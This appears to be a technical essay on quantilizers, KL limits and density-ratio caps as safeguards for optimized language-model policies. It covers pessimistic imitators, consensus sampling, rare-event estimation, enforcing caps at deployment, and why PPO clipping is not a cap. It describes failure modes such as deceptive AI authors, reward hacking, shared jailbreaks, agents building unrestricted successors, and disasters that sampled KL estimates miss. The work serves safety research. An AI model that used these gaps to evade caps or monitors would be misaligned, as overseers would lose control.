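Cohen and colleagues say the experiment does not confirm one step of their theory, that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. Silence was simple and probably optimal in this task, but its optimality was not what made it simple. Mixtral is also not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, and its silence was unhelpful rather than catastrophic. The experiment does support the claim that an optimizer can steer an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely show, and keep it there with little KL divergence.

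### Quantilizing a generative model

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a similar concern without the formal theory. The post proposes building the base distribution by prompting a model trained on human text to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model may instead write as someone who only believes they are good. Prompting for an unusually capable author could produce better work, but the post warns that it also raises the odds of harm. For example, a brilliant biologist might invent something that makes engineered pandemics more likely. Strong selection can also favour text that no human would write, such as the output of a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist.

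The quantilizer's cap limits how far selection can favour such text. But prompting for a more capable author replaces the base distribution, and the cap does not limit how much more common deceptive authors become in the new one.

One commenter on the post thinks the trade-off between selection and safety matters fairly little compared with the risk that the training distribution was already unsafe. That seems right when selection is weak. A cap of 10 adds little risk to a harmless base, and it cannot make a base safe if that base causes serious harm in one decision out of ten. Another commenter suggests asking only for fairly good research and repeatedly training the model on its own output, so that its standard of "fairly good" rises. As with resetting the reference policy, closeness is then measured each round from a base that has moved. The post's author replies that a continuous path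 may lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base instead of the divergence. They use the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which is designed to underestimate the probability of every action. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. Where the models give different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator requests an action from the demonstrator.

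Suppose one model gives an ordinary action probability 1, and another, which has 1 per cent of the weight, gives the ordinary action probability 0.7 and a disaster 0.3. A Bayesian average gives the disaster probability 0.003, which an optimizer can amplify. If both models are in the set, the pessimistic imitator gives the disaster probability 0 and the ordinary action 0.7, and asks for help the other 30 per cent of the time.

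If the true demonstrator τ is one of the models the imitator γ keeps, no action is more probable under γ than under τ. KL(π‖γ) is then at least KL(π‖τ), so any KL limit on the policy π relative to the imitator also holds relative to the demonstrator. A ratio cap carries over too, since π(a) ≤ M · γ(a) ≤ M · τ(a). In a single decision, the cap therefore keeps the expected cost of the policy's own actions to at most M times the demonstrator's, which is the guarantee a quantilizer is designed to give. Even with this base, a KL limit still protects poorly against very rare disasters.

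The true demonstrator stays in the set for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. The price is the requests for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the probabilities of asking, added up over all time, have a finite expected total. Requests therefore become rarer, though their total number may be infinite. The limit on the expected total is

A · (24/w + 12) / α³,

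where A is the number of possible actions.

They also ran a toy example in which the imitator learns to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's three clients. It has about half a million models of the demonstrator, and α is 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, or in roughly 4 per cent of the cases where a client wanted a recommendation. No client left the agency in 20 runs. The theory guarantees much less than this. If all the models start with equal weight, the formula limits the number of requests for help to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which would allow one at every step.

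The method also requires the true demonstrator to be among its models, and α to be smaller than a weight the designers can only estimate. No one has a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues think that several separately trained models might approximate this set of models, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the trained models cover all the relevant hypotheses.

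### Objections and later proposals

In a LessWrong discussion of work by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objects that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another answers that where past rewards are a reliable guide to future ones, past behaviour is probably a guide to normal behaviour too. The first replies that rewards generalize further than behaviour, because a person can reward a cure for malaria even if finding it takes steps no person would think of. Cohen and colleagues accept some of this, and claim only that their approach could lead to non-catastrophic and "decently-superhuman" performance.

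*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) avoids the limitation by making the reward model pessimistic and leaving the base distribution unchanged. In its experiments, policies trained on the pessimistic reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, and performed well at a large KL divergence, so a large divergence does not always indicate reward hacking. The approach depends on the reward model being pessimistic about the right things, so it offers no guarantee against harms that nobody thought to measure.

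Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build the pessimism into the agent's prior, which allows rewards as low as −L even though true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from novelty and much to lose, and it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. The proof uses the earlier argument to the designers' advantage, because no data can rule out worlds in which an unprecedented event E brings a reward of −L forever. These worlds keep a share of the prior that depends on how simple E is. If L is at least a constant times 2^K, where K is the number of bits needed to describe E, the agent's optimizing policy never triggers E before a mentor does.

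For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least about 10³⁰ times that constant. Ebtekar and Cohen prove a limit on how often the agent yields to a mentor for safety, but this limit grows in proportion to L, so strong protection comes with only a very weak guarantee that the agent will act independently of the mentor. They also note that the agent is not computable, avoids beneficial as well as harmful novelty, and might build a successor without the same restrictions.

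*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm that developers could run today. It uses several models and assumes that s of them are safe, but doesn't require knowing which ones. It picks a model at random, draws a response from it, and computes that response's probability under every model. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it has accepted nothing after R draws, it abstains. With three models and s = 2, a response with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0012 and 0.3 has only a 1.1 per cent chance of acceptance, because one model gives it a far higher probability than the other two do.

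The resulting distribution obeys a ratio cap of R relative to the average of any s of the models, including the safest ones. This gives a quantilizer's guarantee without requiring the designers to identify the base. However, the algorithm sometimes abstains. If the averages of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to each response sum to 0.1 over all responses, it abstains 35 per cent of the time with R = 10 and 0.5 per cent with R = 50. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, which would make abstention far more common.

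The algorithm also gives no protection against a fault that all the models share. Kalai and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks that work on many models. The fault described by Cohen and colleagues' theorem may be another example. Each Bayesian imitator that has never seen E assigns some probability to optimizing once E happens, so several of them could have this fault in common. The pessimistic imitator avoids this by taking the minimum over individual hypotheses about the demonstrator, before averaging mixes the optimizer into every imitator.

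## What measured ratios can show about a trained policy

A developer who has both models can compute the density ratio of any response. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, so the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the differences between the two models' log-probabilities for each token. This sum is exact apart from rounding. Averaging the log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy gives an estimate of the KL divergence.

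The largest ratio over all responses cannot be measured, because there are far too many responses to check. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even GPT-2, a small model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token sequences. Finding one response with a ratio of a million rules out every cap below a million, but a cap is not proven just because a search finds no response that exceeds it.

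### What a clean sample proves

If an evaluator draws n responses from the policy and none has a ratio above M, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the policy exceeds M less than 3/n of the time. This is because, if the policy exceeded M with probability x, the chance of drawing no response above M would be (1 − x)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when x is about 3/n. The bound also holds if the evaluator sets M afterwards, to the largest ratio in the sample.

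The result is an approximate ratio cap that requires no assumption about how the ratios are distributed. With 10,000 clean samples, the policy's expected cost is at most M times the base policy's plus 0.0003 times the worst possible cost. If the worst cost is 100 units, the extra term is 0.03 units and hardly matters. If the worst cost is a billion units, the extra term is 300,000 units, and reducing it to one unit would take three billion clean samples. With 10,000 clean samples, up to 300 in a million responses could also still have ratios above M.

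The confidence statement covers only the mix of prompts that the evaluator sampled. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model write 25 paraphrases of each harmful request, without trying to trick the model under test. They estimated that Qwen2.5-7B would give a harmful answer to one request with probability 0.0002, and to a paraphrase of that request with probability 0.45.

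### How an estimated KL divergence can miss a disaster

The policy that causes a disaster once in a thousand decisions, where the base causes one once in a billion, has a KL divergence of 0.0128 nats from the base. A sample of 500 responses contains no disaster about 61 per cent of the time, since 0.999⁵⁰⁰ is 0.61. The policy makes ordinary responses slightly less likely than the base does, so a sample with no disaster gives an estimate of −0.0010 nats. A sample with exactly one disaster gives 0.027 nats, about twice the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but no sample of this size gives one close to the true value.

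A true KL divergence is never negative, so an evaluator who gets a negative estimate can at least tell that the sample is too small. Many RLHF libraries use an estimator proposed by John Schulman that removes this check. It adds γ/π − 1, which averages zero over the policy's responses, to each log-ratio, and this makes every term non-negative. On the 500 ordinary responses, it would return 0.0000005 nats.

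*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes an estimator that uses the same sampled text but computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position, over the whole vocabulary, and adds up the results. The estimate is never negative, and its variance is no higher than that of the plain average. The paper tests it on a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews, whose KL divergence from the original was about 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the plain average had a standard deviation of 0.16 and the new estimator 0.11. Schulman's estimator gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, because the ratio γ/π was very large for some negative reviews that the original model often wrote and the tuned model rarely did.

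The new estimator can detect a disaster that does not occur in the sample. If the disaster depends only on the first token, the calculation at the first position includes that token whether or not the policy chose it, so a single response gives the correct 0.0128 nats.

Measured ratios can miss a difference between the policy and the base model that appears only after a rare opening. Suppose both models write a certain opening once in 1,000 responses. After it, the base model causes a disaster once in a million times and the policy always does. The overall probabilities of disaster are again one in a billion and one in a thousand, and the KL divergence is 0.0138 nats. But 61 per cent of samples of 500 responses don't contain the opening, and for those samples all three estimators return exactly zero.

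### Estimating the ratio for a named event

An evaluator who can describe a disaster can estimate its probability under the policy and under the base, then divide the first by the second. The result estimates the ratio for the whole class of responses that cause the disaster.

Examples of harmful answers can be hard to find. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful answer. To reduce the sampling needed, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then used importance sampling to estimate the original model's rate. This method matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities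 of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training an altered copy of the model to produce them. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 and a model with 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. The estimates are still rough, though. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 per cent of runs were off by no more than a factor of about 16. If the estimates for the policy and the base were off by that much in opposite directions, their ratio would be off by a factor of about 250.

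When training has made an event much more common, we can use the policy's responses to estimate the event's probability under the base. In the first disaster example, 10,000 responses from the policy contain about ten disasters. Each has a density ratio of a million, so weighting each by a millionth gives an estimate of one in a billion for the base. Sampling from the base directly would take billions of responses. The weighted estimate tends to be too low if the base reaches the disaster in ways that the policy rarely uses, a problem that Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. The ratio of the event's probability under the policy to that under the base then looks larger than it is, which is the safer error.

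Other methods can err in the unsafe direction. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied the related problem of estimating how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to this problem with models of one to four layers and probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that search over inputs often found none that triggered the token, and so estimated its probability as zero. A method that recombines the model's internal activations tended to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu note that overestimates may suit a cautious audit of catastrophic risk. This applies to the policy's probability of disaster, but overestimating the base's probability makes the ratio look too small.

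Methods that use little compute also tend to find an unrepresentative set of examples. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sampled a billion responses from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to obtain true examples of behaviours with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. They then tested whether other methods could produce a similar range of examples with less compute, and none was both efficient and faithful. Prompting and other methods that require no training stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on true examples needed about a million runs to match them.

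Extrapolation can also reduce the number of samples needed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used 900 queries to predict the highest probability of bad behaviour among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that both sets of queries come from the same distribution and that the risk keeps growing in the pattern seen so far, which may not be true of a fault that depends on one unusual opening.

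All of these methods require someone to specify the behaviour and a reliable way to recognize it. They can show that training made one kind of harm more or less likely, but the quantilizer's guarantee also covers harms that nobody has thought of.

### Enforcing a cap

A developer who cannot verify a ratio cap can impose one when the policy is used. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, replace the policy with a distribution proportional to

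min( π(a), M · γ(a) ).

One way to sample from it is to draw a response from the policy and compute its ratio R. If R is at most M, the system releases the response. If R is larger, the system releases it with probability M/R, and otherwise discards it and draws again.

In the disaster example with M = 100, the system releases only one in 10,000 of the disastrous responses the policy produces. This lowers the probability of disaster from one in a thousand to about one in ten million, and the expected cost from a million units to about 100. The system discards only about one response in a thousand.

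A small KL divergence limits how often the system would have to discard a response to add the quantilizer's guarantee. At 0.01 nats, the bound from Chen and colleagues implies that a threshold of 100 leads the system to discard at most 0.28 per cent of responses.

Discarding some responses makes the others more likely, so the actual cap is M divided by the fraction of draws that the system keeps. In the disaster example, the actual cap is almost exactly 100. But suppose a policy ends every response with a fixed phrase that the base uses once in a million responses, and changes nothing else. Every response then has a ratio of a million, and the system keeps one draw in 10,000, so the actual cap is still a million. The developer can avoid this by releasing a response from the base whenever the system discards the first draw. The cap is then at most M + 1, though almost every response in the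 fixed-phrase example would come from the base.

Prinster and colleagues choose M from data on the harm the base policy caused. The user sets a tolerable average loss, and the method raises M until the estimated loss would exceed it. The estimate includes an allowance for a worst-case outcome that the data do not contain. The guarantee requires a known maximum loss and a base policy whose average loss is already tolerable. It holds on average over situations and calibration data, not in each situation, and it weakens if replacing one data point could change M substantially.

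In one test, a small language model proposed sequences in a simplified version of biomolecular design. Without control, over 80 per cent of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept this share near the chosen limit. Moderate limits also slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences.

Calibration is much less informative about very rare disasters. With 10,000 harmless examples from the base and M = 100, one unseen outcome could have about 1 per cent of the total weight, so the method would have to allow for an average loss of about 1 per cent of the maximum. The cap still limits expected harm to about 100 times the base's, including harm that does not appear in the calibration data.

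The system must apply the cap to a complete response or, for a long task, the whole plan before any of it takes effect. It cannot discard an email that an agent has already sent, and if it checks each step separately, the caps for the steps multiply together.

### Why clipping during training is not a cap

PPO and many training methods based on it already contain something that looks like a ratio cap. For each token in a training sample, the objective includes the term

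min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where r is a probability ratio for that token and A, the advantage, measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, this seems to stop any token from becoming more than 1.2 times as likely.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio compares the current policy with the one that generated the sample. It does not measure the total change from the original base, because the comparison restarts with each new batch. A small probability that rose by 20 per cent 100 times in succession would grow about 80-million-fold. The probability of a 100-token response would grow by the same factor in a single round if each token had a ratio of 1.2.

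Clipping also does not keep each token's ratio within the clipping range. According to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), clipping switches off a token's gradient once the ratio has left the range and moving further out would improve the objective. Clipping does not move the ratio back, and updates for other tokens can push it further out because all tokens share the same network weights. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cites earlier research finding that PPO cannot keep the ratios within the clipping range.

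Clipping acts only on tokens in the training sample, so if a rare token never appears there, training can change its probability without any clipping. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes clipping as a constraint on a noisy, single-sample estimate of the divergence.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A KL estimate from sampled responses | The average log-ratio is about this large on common responses | Ratios on responses too rare to appear in the sample |
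| n samples with no ratio above M | The policy exceeds M less than 3/n of the time on these prompts, with 95% confidence | How costly the remaining responses are |
| Estimated probabilities of a named event under both models | Training made this event roughly so many times likelier | Every event that nobody named |
| A cap enforced on whole responses | Expected cost is at most the cap times the base's, for any non-negative cost | Whether the base's expected cost is small |
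| Per-token clipping in training | Training had less incentive to make large changes to sampled tokens | How far the policy is from the base |

### Bounded harm and mild optimization

A bound on the density ratio limits expected harm, but the ratio doesn't measure how strongly a policy optimizes. The policy that adds a fixed phrase to every response has a density ratio of a million on everything it writes, and a KL divergence of 13.8 nats. If the phrase is harmless, the policy does no more harm than the base and may not be pursuing any goal. A large ratio means the general guarantee is weak, so someone has to look at what changed to find out whether it matters.

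A small ratio can also come from a very powerful search. Suppose an agent examines a billion plans and always picks the same one, which the base policy picks half the time. Its largest density ratio is 2, so its expected harm is at most twice the base policy's. Both numbers would be the same if the agent had picked that plan without searching at all.

A ratio cap limits optimization in the sense of selection, because the policy cannot concentrate on actions that the base almost never takes. It does not limit how much the agent plans or how well it understands the consequences. A small KL divergence does not ensure even the limit on selection, since selection can still be extreme in a few decisions.

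### The limited-bits objection

One objection to quantilizers is that they are equivalent to full optimizers with a restricted output. An optimizer that can send only n bits can choose among 2ⁿ messages. Suppose each message refers to an entry on a shared list of random draws from the base. If the list has 3/q entries, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one is in the top fraction q, and the optimizer needs log₂(3/q) bits to pick the best one. For q of one in a million, that is about 21.5 bits, slightly more than the 19.9 bits given by log₂(1/q). The restricted optimizer therefore scores about as well as the quantilizer.

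The argument also works in the other direction if the base favours strategies with short descriptions. If the best n-bit strategy has a base probability of at least q, a quantilizer with that q chooses only strategies that score at least as well. By this objection, anyone who doubts that restricting a powerful AI's output would make it safe should have the same doubts about quantilizers. Twenty bits are enough to pick one program out of a million, and that program could be an unrestricted optimizer.

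The equivalence concerns scores, but the quantilizer's theorem bounds expected cost relative to the base. An optimizer that must choose from 3/q draws from the base is doing best-of-n sampling, so its expected cost is at most 3/q times the base's, however it chooses. If the base is safe enough, this restricted optimizer is safe for the same reason as the quantilizer. An AI that can send any 20-bit message has no such guarantee unless we have reason to think a typical 20-bit message does little harm.

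The second half of the argument also needs a base that gives short programs substantial probability, as some learned imitations might. Suppose the highest-scoring option is a 20-bit program that would start an unsafe optimizer. A base that picks 20-bit programs at random would run it about once in a million times, so a quantilizer with q of one in a million could run it almost every time. If the base instead consists of human actions, and people would run the program only once in 10³⁰ decisions, the same quantilizer would run it at most once in 10²⁴ decisions.

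A quantilizer may reason as powerfully as a maximizer when it ranks its options. The theorem does not describe that reasoning, and a measured ratio gives no direct evidence about it. The guarantee also assumes that the agent affects the world only through the action it selects. If ranking the options involves running experiments or sending messages, those steps can do harm that the cap on the final action does not cover.
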